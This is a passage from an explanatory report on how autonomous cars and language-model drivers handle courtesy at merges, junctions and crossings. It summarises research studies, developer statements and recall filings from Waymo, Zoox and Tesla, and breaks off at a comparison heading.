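A car could also copy the drivers around it while it is on the road. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) proposes this for situations the car does not understand. If everybody else moves over for an ambulance, the car should too, even if nobody has taught it about ambulances.

The car has to work out when to follow and what to copy. Landolfi and Dragan used the spread, or variance, of other drivers' movements. Their program looks at cars that have passed through the robot's present position, cars in its lane, and cars nearby on the road. For each group it measures how position and direction are changing, then adds a penalty to the car's ordinary objective:

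penalty = difference between the car's movement and the group's average ÷ variance within the group

If three cars are driving at 31, 32 and 33 km/h, the variance of their speeds is 1. If they are driving at 15, 32 and 49 km/h, the average is still 32 but the variance is 289, so the pull towards that average is 289 times weaker. In a simulated case where other cars kept the same speed but changed lanes in different directions, the program copied only their speed.

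The simulated car swerved around a stalled vehicle it could not detect, because the three cars ahead had swerved. It moved over for an ambulance and sped up in fast traffic. In the fourth scenario, three cars ahead left the highway, as their routes required, and the simulated car followed them off although its route went straight on.

Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of these scenarios, each with a cohesive car and an ordinary one. Their statistics imply that there were 12 participants. People rated the cohesive car as safer and less frustrating, and were more willing to share the road with it. Because the ordinary car had crashed into the stalled vehicle, the researchers repeated the study without that scenario. Despite the wrong exit, 83% still preferred to ride in the cohesive car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. One person preferred to share the road with the cohesive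 car but ride in the ordinary one.

Those percentages probably represent 10 and 11 people out of 12, and the participants only watched short simulations. The other car was also a weak comparison, since it ignored an ambulance. Still, the study shows that a missed exit bothers people less than expected.

The method could fail badly in a fleet. When more than twenty Waymos queued behind a van on Brannan Street, a cohesive car arriving next would have found them in near-perfect agreement and joined the queue. At the broken railway gate in the same video, it might have followed the human drivers across the tracks without checking for a train. Landolfi and Dragan accept that the method is not a permanent solution and that, with enough features to compare, a car will always find something to follow.

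### Language models at a merge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have been trained on a great deal of writing about driving and manners. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested whether two such models behave like people at a merge. They wanted realistic drivers for simulated traffic and were not proposing that chatbots drive real cars.

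In the original experiment, pairs of volunteers drove towards a merging point in a simulator. They controlled only their speed, neither had right of way, and they could not talk. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions, ten times each. Two copies of a model drove the two cars. Once a second, each copy received a written description of the situation, decided whether to merge first or yield, and returned a plan for its acceleration.

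| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap was almost the same as the human average, but that average excludes the trials in which it crashed. A developer who compared only average gaps would have chosen Gemini, even though it crashed nine times as often as people did. o3 never crashed, but it left a gap more than twice as large as people did, and both cars nearly always adjusted. Simulated traffic made up of o3 drivers would be unusually accommodating, so a timid robotaxi would perform better in it than on a real street.

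Like people, o3 and Gemini were more likely to go first if they were on course to arrive ahead. But for the same expected lead, people were less likely to go first in the faster car, perhaps because that car starts further back and the other driver seems to be in front. Being in the faster car had no clear effect on o3 and made Gemini more likely to go first.

Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. Gemini's collision rate fell to 14.6% when the researchers removed the request to drive like a human, and rose to 30.9% when they removed the request to avoid collisions. Such sensitivity would make either model hard to rely on. However, both models date from 2025 and the task had only one dimension, so the figures are weak evidence about newer models.

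In *Self-Driving Negotiator*, Kumar (2026) tested language models as drivers in three tasks described entirely in text. In the first, two cars meet at a junction, and the other driver may yield or keep coming. In the second, a pedestrian may be about to cross or may only step towards the road and stop. In the third, the model has to merge, and the driver in the lane may or may not make room. The model has to infer the other person's intention from their movements. Each model attempted each task 200 times, and the figures are the percentages of attempts it completed without a collision.

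| Driver | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 83 | 71 | 50 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 49 | 56 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 44 | 50 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98 | 17 | 52 | 56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58 | 58 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 62 | 39 | 47 |
| A program that always goes | 49 | 61 | 64 | 58 |

At the merge, every model did worse than a program that always went ahead. A program following a short set of hand-written rules succeeded every time by slowing down and pulling in behind any driver who would not make room. The models tended to hesitate or yield too much.

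DeepSeek did best at the junction and worst with the pedestrian, where it ran out of time in 65% of attempts. It braked for people who were not going to cross, then edged forward without getting past. The car that stopped for 11 seconds beside the family at the kerb behaved similarly. Mistral's model had a different problem at the junction. It chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's behaviour 92% of the time but often mistimed it, and got through in only 58% of attempts.

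In a harder version of the junction task, the other driver pretended to yield and then kept coming. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 40%, while Gemini's stayed close to 100%, apparently because it waited until the other car had actually committed.

None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The benchmark also counts any merge without a collision as a success, even if it forces the other driver to brake. Always going scores high partly because these forced merges count.

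Companies are more likely to use such models to guide other driving software than to control the car directly. Waymo says that they are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, but good at interpreting unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals after a crash. Its cars use one, trained with Google's Gemini, to give hints to faster software. A hint that it is polite to let someone in could be useful, but the faster software still has to get the timing right.

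### Whether habits carry over between cities

A system trained to copy human drivers learns the manners of the place where its training data was recorded. Suppose that drivers in one city usually go first at a merge and drivers in another usually yield. A network trained on both, with no way to tell them apart, learns that each happens about half the time, which makes it too timid for one city and too pushy for the other. If it can recognise the cities from its camera images, it could learn both sets of manners, but in a third city it might choose between them based on what the buildings look like.

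Some habits seem widespread, such as leaving the car behind too little room when changing lanes, which was about equally common in the German and Chinese recordings. That comparison covers only distances on motorways, not who waves whom through on a narrow street.

Xu and colleagues included some cities only in their test set, to see how well models handle unfamiliar places. They withheld the cities' names, so outsiders cannot compare a model's mistakes with local customs. They also found that training on additional driving datasets clearly helped some models built on language models, but only slightly improved models that produce a path by gradually refining random noise. They suggest that written reasoning transfers better between places than visual patterns do. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and the entries differed in many other ways. A model may also score higher because it recognises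 unfamiliar roadworks, without being any better at judging when to let another driver in.

A direct test would train a network on recordings from one city, put it in simulated traffic modelled on another, and count how often the simulated drivers had to brake or wait for it. Companies with cars in several cities could also compare logs between them. If the same software makes drivers behind the car brake, honk or pull round more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix on similar streets, local expectations are one likely reason.

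## Experiments in which people meet a car or its stand-in

To find out how people would respond to a new kind of car, researchers have to put them in front of the car or a stand-in. A simulation can't show this, because a simulated driver gives way as often as its programmer decided it should.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing used a picture on a screen in place of a car in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. They turned an encounter at a crossing into a game, recorded people playing each other 3,456 times and identified what distinguished good crossings from bad ones. They then wrote these findings into instructions for computer players, and pairs of one person and one such player outscored pairs of people.

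### The crossing game

One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their straight paths cross. On average, the pedestrian starts 15 m from the crossing point at 1.5 m/s and the vehicle 30 m away at 3 m/s, so they would meet after ten seconds if neither changed speed. The players can speed up or slow down with the plus and minus keys, but they can't steer or wave.

The scoring rewards going first, but it also rewards settling the matter quickly:

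- Each player starts with 50 points.
- Every second of speeding up or slowing down costs about 17 points, until the 50 are gone.
- Whoever crosses first gets another 50.
- After a collision, the vehicle's player ends with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

A pair can score at most 150 together, when one crosses first and neither has changed speed. The lowest total without a collision is 50.

The 96 players, half of them women and half under 30, came in groups of three. In each round two of them played each other and the third played a program, and nobody knew who or what they were facing. This made it harder to learn one opponent's habits. Each person's pay depended on their final ranking, so a player could in principle gain by making an opponent do worse.

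### Three principles behind a good crossing

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the two players' combined score. In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In middle-scoring games, both accelerated and then one braked. In the worst games without a collision, both accelerated and then both braked. The researchers found three principles that separated the good games from the bad.

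**Outcome predictability** means that both players can tell early how the encounter will end. To measure it, the researchers trained a neural network on the recorded games. From the last second of movement, it estimates the probability *p* of each possible outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision). The uncertainty is then

entropy = −sum of *p* × log<sub>2</sub> *p*

The entropy is 0.57 bits if the network gives "vehicle first" a 90% chance and the other two outcomes 5% each, and 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely. Adding up the entropy over time penalises a crossing that stays undecided for long. The researchers set the cutoff for a good game at a total of 5.27, an average of about 0.85 bits over a typical six-second game. A taxi that creeps forward at a merge, stops and creeps again would keep the entropy high throughout.

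**Value alignment** uses social value orientation, an angle that measures how much weight a person gives to another's outcome. In good games the two players' angles add up to about 90 degrees, for example 20 for the vehicle's player and 70 for the pedestrian's.

| Player | Weight on the vehicle's outcome | Weight on the pedestrian's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, at 20° | cos 20° = 0.94 | sin 20° = 0.34 |
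| Pedestrian, at 70° | sin 70° = 0.94 | cos 70° = 0.34 |

The rows match because the cosine of an angle equals the sine of 90 degrees minus that angle. Both players give the vehicle's outcome almost three times as much weight as the pedestrian's, so the vehicle goes and the pedestrian yields. Each would try to go first if both were at 20 degrees, and each would wait for the other if both were at 70.

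But two angles of 45 degrees also add up to 90, and then neither player has a reason to go first. Players whose angles add up to 90 agree on how much each outcome matters, but they may not have settled who goes first.

The researchers also had to calculate the angles from speeds, since they could not see anyone's motives. In their formulas, a player's own reward rises with their average speed so far and with how far their present speed exceeds the usual speed. The other player's reward rises with that player's average speed so far. When the two angles are combined, the average speeds cancel out:

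tan(vehicle's angle) × tan(pedestrian's angle) = e<sup>−(*v* + *p*)</sup>

Here *v* and *p* are how far the vehicle and the pedestrian exceed their usual speeds. The angles add up to 90 degrees whenever *v* + *p* is zero. This happens when one speeds up and the other slows down by the same amount, but also when both head for the crossing point at their usual speeds. The sum of the angles therefore shows whether the pair as a whole is moving faster or slower than usual, and it can fail to detect a conflict that neither has begun to resolve.

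**Advantage awareness** means that the better-placed player goes first. The researchers varied the players' starting positions by a metre or two and their starting speeds by a fraction of a metre per second. Both affected who went first, but position mattered more (an association of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.18 for speed). Even from an equal start, the vehicle went first more often, which the researchers attribute to its smaller collision penalty. This principle has no running measure like the entropy. The researchers turned it into advice to accelerate at the start when closer or faster, and later to be bolder as a vehicle and more careful as a pedestrian.

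The advice to vehicles describes what players did, but it would make a poor rule for drivers. Pedestrians in the game gave way because they had more to lose. On a street, many people would say the driver should give way for that same reason.

### Five language models and four sets of instructions

Yang and colleagues next tested whether language models could play the game. They chose small, fast models to imitate the time pressure on a human player: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model took over from a human at 6,924 moments in the recorded games and set a target speed every half-second for two seconds, while the experiment replayed the other player's movements. The outcome-predicting network then estimated how likely the model was to collide and to cross first.

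| Instructions | What they added | Result compared with human players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Only the rules, the scoring and recent movements | Four models raised the risk of collision, and only Doubao went first more often in return. GPT was safer but went first less often. |
| Infer intent | Predict the other player's next second before acting | No significant improvement on the plain instructions |
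| Risk-averse | Fear a collision more than you want to cross | Fewer expected collisions, but the models went first less often than people |
| Norm-based | The three principles, with running values for entropy and the angles | DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had fewer expected collisions and went first as often as people. Doubao went first more often at no extra risk. GPT was safer but still went first less often. |

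The risk-averse instructions made the models more cautious. Llama braked at 57% of the moments, up from 39% under the plain instructions, and GPT accelerated at only 11%. Asking a model to infer the other player's intention barely changed its choices, which isn't very surprising, because knowing what someone is about to do doesn't determine who should go first.

The comparison unfairly favored the norm-based instructions, though, because they included advice on whether to accelerate at the start and entropy values from a network trained on thousands of human games. The other instructions included only positions, speeds and estimated arrival times. The test shows that the norm-based instructions help as a whole, but some of the benefit may come from the extra information.

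The researchers also tested the principles separately on DeepSeek. Each one lowered the expected risk of collision, and all three together lowered it most. Advantage awareness added little against replayed humans but a great deal when a computer player met a copy of itself, because two identical players need something to break the tie. Two robotaxis with the same software would have this problem if they met on a narrow street.

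### Computer players against people

Language models are too slow for a six-second game, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each set of instructions. Each of 24 new people then played 18 games against each network, 72 in all, believing the opponent was another participant.

The combined score was nearly four times as high with the norm-based player as with the plain one, and 43% higher than for human pairs. People scored an average of 68 against the norm-based player. The other figures below are approximate, calculated from that average and the published ratios.

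| Opponent | Opponent's score | Person's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Infer intent | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Risk-averse | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| Norm-based | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 84 |

The people got most of the gain over human pairs. If both sides lost the same number of points for changing speed, the 16-point difference means people crossed first in about two games out of three.

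The 43% also depends heavily on the collision penalties. A pair that averages 120 points when it avoids collisions drops to 83, almost exactly the human average, if it collides in one game out of ten. The norm-based player may have scored higher mainly because it crashed less. Human scores also varied widely between groups. In one group of three, the players averaged 26, 8 and 5 points against one another, while in another they averaged 61, 71 and 60.

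In a tournament among programs, those trained only to copy the recorded humans did worse than the norm-based one. The program trained on only the best games did worse than those trained on a wider mix, apparently because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. Imitation learning has the same weakness when used for driving.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a player whose reward included the principles. Its estimated collision risk was about 5%, compared with 15% for a player trained only on its own score. But the new reward also counted the pair's combined expected score and doubled the weight on collision risk, so the difference can't be attributed to the three principles alone.

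These results are hard to apply to a real street, mainly because players lose points instead of getting hurt. Ignoring the penalty for changing speed, a player who yields keeps 50 points and one who crosses first has 100. The vehicle's player therefore does better on average by going if the chance of a collision is below one in four, and the pedestrian's player if it is below one in five. Nobody would take such a risk at a real crossing to save a few seconds. Tapping a key is also quicker and cruder than easing off a pedal, and the sessions lasted less than an hour, so the players had little time to develop the kind of habits that neighbours do.

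### Merging with a person or a machine

Experiments in which people drive with pedals support one of the three principles. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people merge 110 times each on linked screens. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds. Mohammad and colleagues later compared language models with these drivers.

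The starting positions and speeds mostly decided who went first. In five of the 11 starting conditions, the driver on the same side went first every time in all nine pairs. Each extra metre of a driver's projected lead at the merge roughly tripled that driver's odds of going first. In most merges without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down from the start, so both had usually expected the same driver to go first before either touched a pedal.

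Traffic recordings can mislead anyone who infers drivers' character from them. Siebinga and colleagues discuss a study that labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. Some of the drivers labelled rude may have been too far ahead to do anything else. The simulator probably made the outcome more regular than it would be on a road, because the drivers saw both cars from above and faced the same opponent throughout.

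In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets make 40 merges each. The participants thought they were always driving against each other, but half the time the other car was run by a retuned version of a planner that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016. The planner predicts how a human will respond to each move it might make.

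The planner did well by the usual measures. About 3% of merges with it ended in a collision, compared with 1% of merges between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, and they felt safe less often at the moment of merging. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One wrote that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Five of those 13 said they reacted by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious.

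A developer who counted only collisions and completed merges would have missed all of this. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to other cars, because the simulator had no mirrors and most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, where the experiment took place.

### Whether people push in front of automated cars

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, researchers make an ordinary car look driverless by hiding the driver. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes one in the Netherlands, which found that drivers may exploit a supposedly automated car by merging abruptly in front of it. Other researchers doubted this and argued that people's reactions depend more on how much they trust the technology than on how the car drives.

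An empty driver's seat may not matter much to cyclists. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), cyclists met a car that had a visible driver in some rounds and none in others. A few noticed the difference and became curious, confused or more careful. Most said the empty seat did not affect how they behaved, and many paid attention to the car's movements instead.

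*In the driver's mind* (2024) offers a good explanation for the mixed results. Its participants decided whether to overtake as another car approached, and they behaved the same whether that car was automated or human-driven. The paper points out that drivers in two earlier junction experiments accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, but the researchers had told them how the cars would behave. Studies that gave no such information found no significant difference.

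People don't seem to become pushier when a car is called "automated", but they might when they know it will give way. Riley Rojas goes ahead at stop signs when it is a Waymo's turn because she has seen how Waymos drive. Telling volunteers about a car's habits may save the months that a city's residents need to learn them, but it may also prompt the volunteers to test the car.

On real roads, the difference is small. In the recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues studied, drivers cut in 2 m closer to Waymos than to human drivers, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. They were typically going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with about 4 km/h faster than a human driver. The researchers take the higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them. But a faster car also pulls away after cutting in, so a short gap is less aggressive than it looks.

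### A predictable car or a generous one

The best evidence on whether people prefer predictability or generosity comes from *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, the virtual-reality experiment with a car that adjusts to the other driver. Fifty New York drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through a junction with yield signs, where they met the adaptive car, a car that always yielded and a car that never yielded. They rated how they had felt after each of 12 encounters.

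| Feeling | Responsive car compared with the always-yielding car | Responsive car compared with the never-yielding car |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 points lower | No significant difference |
| Relaxation | 0.55 points higher | 0.90 points higher |
| Stress | 0.49 points lower | 0.78 points lower |

The cars' behaviour had a fairly large effect on relaxation and stress, accounting for 18% and 15% of the variation left after other factors. For hesitance the figure was only 2.5%. The never-yielding car was the most stressful, and 20 people called it aggressive, but they knew how to respond. One said its firmness "makes it easy for me to know I should yield". The always-yielding car caused the most hesitation. "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not," said another driver, who waited until the car eventually went.

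The always-yielding car was a poor example of generosity, however, because it only slowed down, crept towards the junction at a constant speed and then drove on. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the driving data and counted who went first. The person did so in 151 of 199 encounters with the always-yielding car, 116 of 200 with the responsive car and 10 of 195 with the never-yielding one. The always-yielding car therefore went first in about a quarter of its encounters. When it did so in one of the layouts, people tended to accelerate early, then brake and wait, then set off again.

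Even so, people preferred the responsive car, which let them go first less often (58% of the time, against 76%). The Tsinghua scores are consistent with this preference, since people earned about 60 points with the risk-averse player and 68 with the norm-based one, though nobody asked them which they liked better. People seem to prefer a car they can predict to one that gives way more often but unclearly. But they found the never-yielding car more stressful than the one that crept, even though it was easy to predict, so predictability isn't enough on its own.

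Drivers' expectations may also differ from the law. When the researchers asked what decides who should yield, 46 of the 50 participants mentioned who arrived first. Only four mentioned the legal rule that, when two cars arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right, so a car that followed this rule perfectly might surprise most of the participants.

Nearly everyone who strongly disliked the never-yielding car said its behaviour was familiar and that they expected to meet it regularly in New York traffic. Drivers elsewhere may expect different behaviour. Most of these experiments took place in a single country, but *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) uses recordings of 42 pairs of drivers in Israel and 43 in New York, who met at virtual junctions where the right of way was unclear.

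A direct test of the question would compare a car that gives way early and obviously, one that gives way hesitantly, and one that clearly goes when it is its turn but never out of turn. It would also need somebody waiting behind the car, which the crossing game and the merging experiments lacked because they involved only two road users at a time.

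## What developers say they changed, and what recall filings reveal

Researchers can compare timid and bold driving in a simulator, but developers can change how boldly a car drives on real streets with a software update. Developers publish little about these updates, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with managers and from the recall reports that companies file with NHTSA.

### From cautious to "confidently assertive"

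On its 2019 web page *Other Drivers*, Waymo said its technology was designed to be "a safe, cautious, and defensive driver". It described staying out of blind spots and not tailgating as "not just courtesies" but safety requirements. At the time, its cars had driven a little over 10 million miles on public roads.

The year before, in August 2018, several residents of Chandler, Arizona, had complained about this caution, telling a reporter "I hate them". Many of the problems occurred at a left turn near Waymo's offices, where drivers have to find their own gap in oncoming traffic. In *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers*, Templeton argued that developers were afraid of early accidents, especially after one of Uber's test cars killed someone in Arizona. He did not blame the sensors, since the vans' lidar could detect traffic 200 metres away. He predicted that developers would eventually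 have to relax, because a timid car would not get far in a city like Boston.

By mid-2025 Waymo's cars were driving noticeably less cautiously. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who had been documenting their behaviour, took the San Francisco Chronicle on a ride to observe it. He was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness from the vehicles", according to SFist's summary of the article. One of the newspaper's examples was a car that started rolling towards a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Most human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules.

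Waymos also seem to behave differently at four-way stops than they used to. Katherine Bindley, who reported on the cars for The Wall Street Journal, said in a radio interview published by WUKY (2025) that Waymos used to let the other driver go when both arrived together. She said a Waymo that arrives first will now generally go first. These are different situations, so her account does not establish what a Waymo does in a tie today.

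Waymo's managers confirmed the change was deliberate. David Margines, its director of product management, told the Chronicle that engineers had been testing behaviours to make the cars less frustrating. He argued that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what people expect of other drivers, and that the new behaviour had made the cars safer. Waymo did not show SFist the data behind that claim.

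Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, gave The Wall Street Journal another reason in December 2025. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

Both reasons are plausible. In the virtual-reality experiment with New York drivers, people found that a car that never yielded was easy to predict but also the most stressful. Waymo also has a commercial reason, because its passengers want to arrive sooner. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told the Journal that she used to avoid them for trips downtown. One had once kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. A bolder car would have helped both Jeffries and the people behind her, but at a merge it can save its passenger time by making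 another driver brake.

### The delivery truck, and what Waymo would not discuss

As an example of a sensible trade-off, Ludwick described a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are also not supposed to obstruct traffic. A human would go round the truck, he said, and Waymos now do the same.

In the rulebook terms described earlier, Waymo has ranked the rule against blocking above the rule against crossing the line, at least in some circumstances. Ludwick did not tell the Journal how long a car waits before it pulls out, which matters to anyone coming the other way. The new behaviour may not be reliable. Almost a year after Ludwick's interview, Herger described an undated video of 23 Waymos queuing behind a van, apparently because of a double line.

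Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking. The Journal had several:

- At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn.
- Seconds later, the same Waymo changed lanes without signalling.
- A Waymo accelerated as soon as a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had passed in front of it.
- A friend of one resident said that a Waymo had slowed down at a junction without quite stopping.
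- Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

The rolling-stop report is the weakest of these, because the Journal got it second-hand and Waymo replied that it designs its cars to stop fully.

"Assertiveness" covers several behaviors that are better judged separately. Setting off beside another car barely delays cross traffic, because those drivers have to wait for the other car anyway. Accelerating close behind a pedestrian saves perhaps a second and can frighten them. Changing lanes without a signal saves no time and gives other drivers less warning. This looks more like a mistake, or a habit picked up from human drivers, than something Waymo would have chosen.

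Neither manager explained whether engineers had lowered a threshold, changed a penalty or trained the software on different examples, so an outsider can't tell which it was. Shortening the gap a car requires at a merge is a fairly contained change, but rewarding the software for making progress could also affect how it drives in situations the engineers hadn't considered.

Waymo's cars also kept hesitating. When Axios asked readers about their experiences in May 2026, one described Waymos freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles and causing traffic jams (*What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, 2026). One anecdote can't show how common this was, but it fits the other complaints from that month. A fleet can be too bold at crosswalks and too timid around a misplaced traffic cone, because different parts of the software may be responsible.

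### Zoox's attempts to keep junctions clear

Some robotaxis run by Zoox, which Amazon owns, broke traffic rules partly to stay out of other people's way. On 26 August 2025, one made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then monitored its fleet for similar cases. By 5 December it had found 62 in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which Zoox submitted that month. None caused a collision. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including test cars with a human driver.

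Zoox identified several causes: its software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, routes had changed unexpectedly, and the cars had made "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic in intersections". In TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025), a spokesperson gave the example of a robotaxi stopping in a crosswalk to avoid blocking a junction at a red light. The spokesperson said some of the manoeuvres were common among human drivers but did not meet the company's standards.

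The recall report does not describe these attempts step by step, but one could go wrong if, for example, the queue beyond the junction stops just after a robotaxi crosses the stop line on a green light.

- If it continues, it will be standing in the junction when the lights change, and the cross traffic won't be able to move.
- If it stops at once, it will be standing in the crosswalk, and pedestrians will have to walk round it.
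- If it tries to squeeze in beside the queue, it may end up across a lane line, facing oncoming cars.

Two of these choices avoid blocking cross traffic by obstructing someone else, and each may break a rule that protects that person. The car could have avoided all three by waiting behind the stop line until there was room on the far side. A considerate driver looks past the junction before entering it, and so makes that decision a few seconds earlier. The Zoox vehicles seem to have rightly tried to avoid blocking cross traffic, but they acted too late.

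To fix this, the planner has to predict that the queue ahead will stop before the car crosses the stop line. Giving more weight to other people's delay would not fix the problem and might make it worse, because a car already past the line would be more likely to swerve out of the way.

The 62 crossings amount to about four a week across the fleet. Zoox did not divide them by cause, so attempts at courtesy may account for most of them or only a few. It also gave no mileage, so there is no rate to compare with other companies or with human drivers, who make similar crossings every day and do not report them.

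Zoox fixed some of the causes with an update on 7 November and installed another on every vehicle on public roads by 19 December, three days before it filed the report. Zoox did not explain what the cars now do at a crowded junction. If they wait longer at the stop line, some drivers behind them will probably think the cars are hesitating.

Zoox had also issued a recall in March 2025 for the opposite fault, unexpected hard braking. NHTSA had opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox vehicles. So recalls can address excessive caution, but only when it might cause a crash.

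### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla programmed its cars to roll through some stop signs on purpose. Its Full Self-Driving software, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2020 the company gave a test version the ability to pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to be true:

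1. The feature was switched on in the driver's profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a clear enough view.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

This rule was written carefully enough that a reader could tell exactly what the car would do. But its fourth and fifth conditions left hardly anyone around to be considerate to, except perhaps a driver behind. Tesla had copied a common habit that saves the people in the car a few seconds. The habit isn't a courtesy norm, because nobody at an empty junction expects anything of the driver.

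Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss its rolling-stop feature, then decided to disable it and recalled 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with rolling stops. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The recall report lists a possible increase in collisions as the risk. Fifteen months of limited testing without a known crash is weak evidence against that risk, particularly since the feature worked only when the car detected no one it could hit, and the danger was that it might fail to detect someone.

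A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. According to Fortune (2023), NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop. Switching off the rolling-stop feature had evidently not made the cars stop properly every time.

### Letting the owner choose

Tesla drivers could choose among driving profiles, then called Chill, Average and Assertive. Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, according to InsideEVs. Assertive also followed the car in front more closely.

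Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, defines the five current profiles mostly by speed and lane changes. Sloth, the default, drives below the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible. Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often.

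Tesla added the Sloth and Mad Max profiles in an update whose release notes appear in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. According to the notes, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." But a car's speed doesn't determine whether it lets others merge. On a road with one lane in each direction, Sloth could easily be the least considerate choice, because everyone behind has to drive at its speed.

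The menu also leaves the choice of profile to the owner, who has the least reason to think about others. Drivers whom the car overtakes or holds up have no say. Schwarting and colleagues' suggestion that users might set their car's social value orientation has the same drawback.

Tesla acknowledges in its manual that every country has its own driving behaviours, which FSD "must adapt to over time". It asks drivers in newly added countries to be "extra attentive", which leaves them to handle any local courtesies the software hasn't yet learned.

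### What regulators have said since

When drivers reported on social media that the more aggressive profile could exceed speed limits, NHTSA said it was gathering information from Tesla. It added that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

Earlier in October 2025, the agency had opened a broader investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA wants to know whether the software acts too unexpectedly for a driver to intervene in time, which would undermine the argument that the driver is responsible.

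In December NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each incident, the agency asked for the software version, the mileage, the location and any warnings the driver received. It did not ask which speed profile the driver had selected. Unless that detail appears in the vehicle logs, the answers won't show whether cars break more laws in Mad Max than in Chill.

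NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026 after the company said it had to review thousands of records by hand, according to CBT News. The investigation was still open in March, when Electrek reported that it was one of three into FSD.

Tesla's Robotaxis have no human driver to hold responsible. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence consists of links to three videos. The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, but Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, doubts that all are in service. Lambert calculates that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

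### The three companies compared

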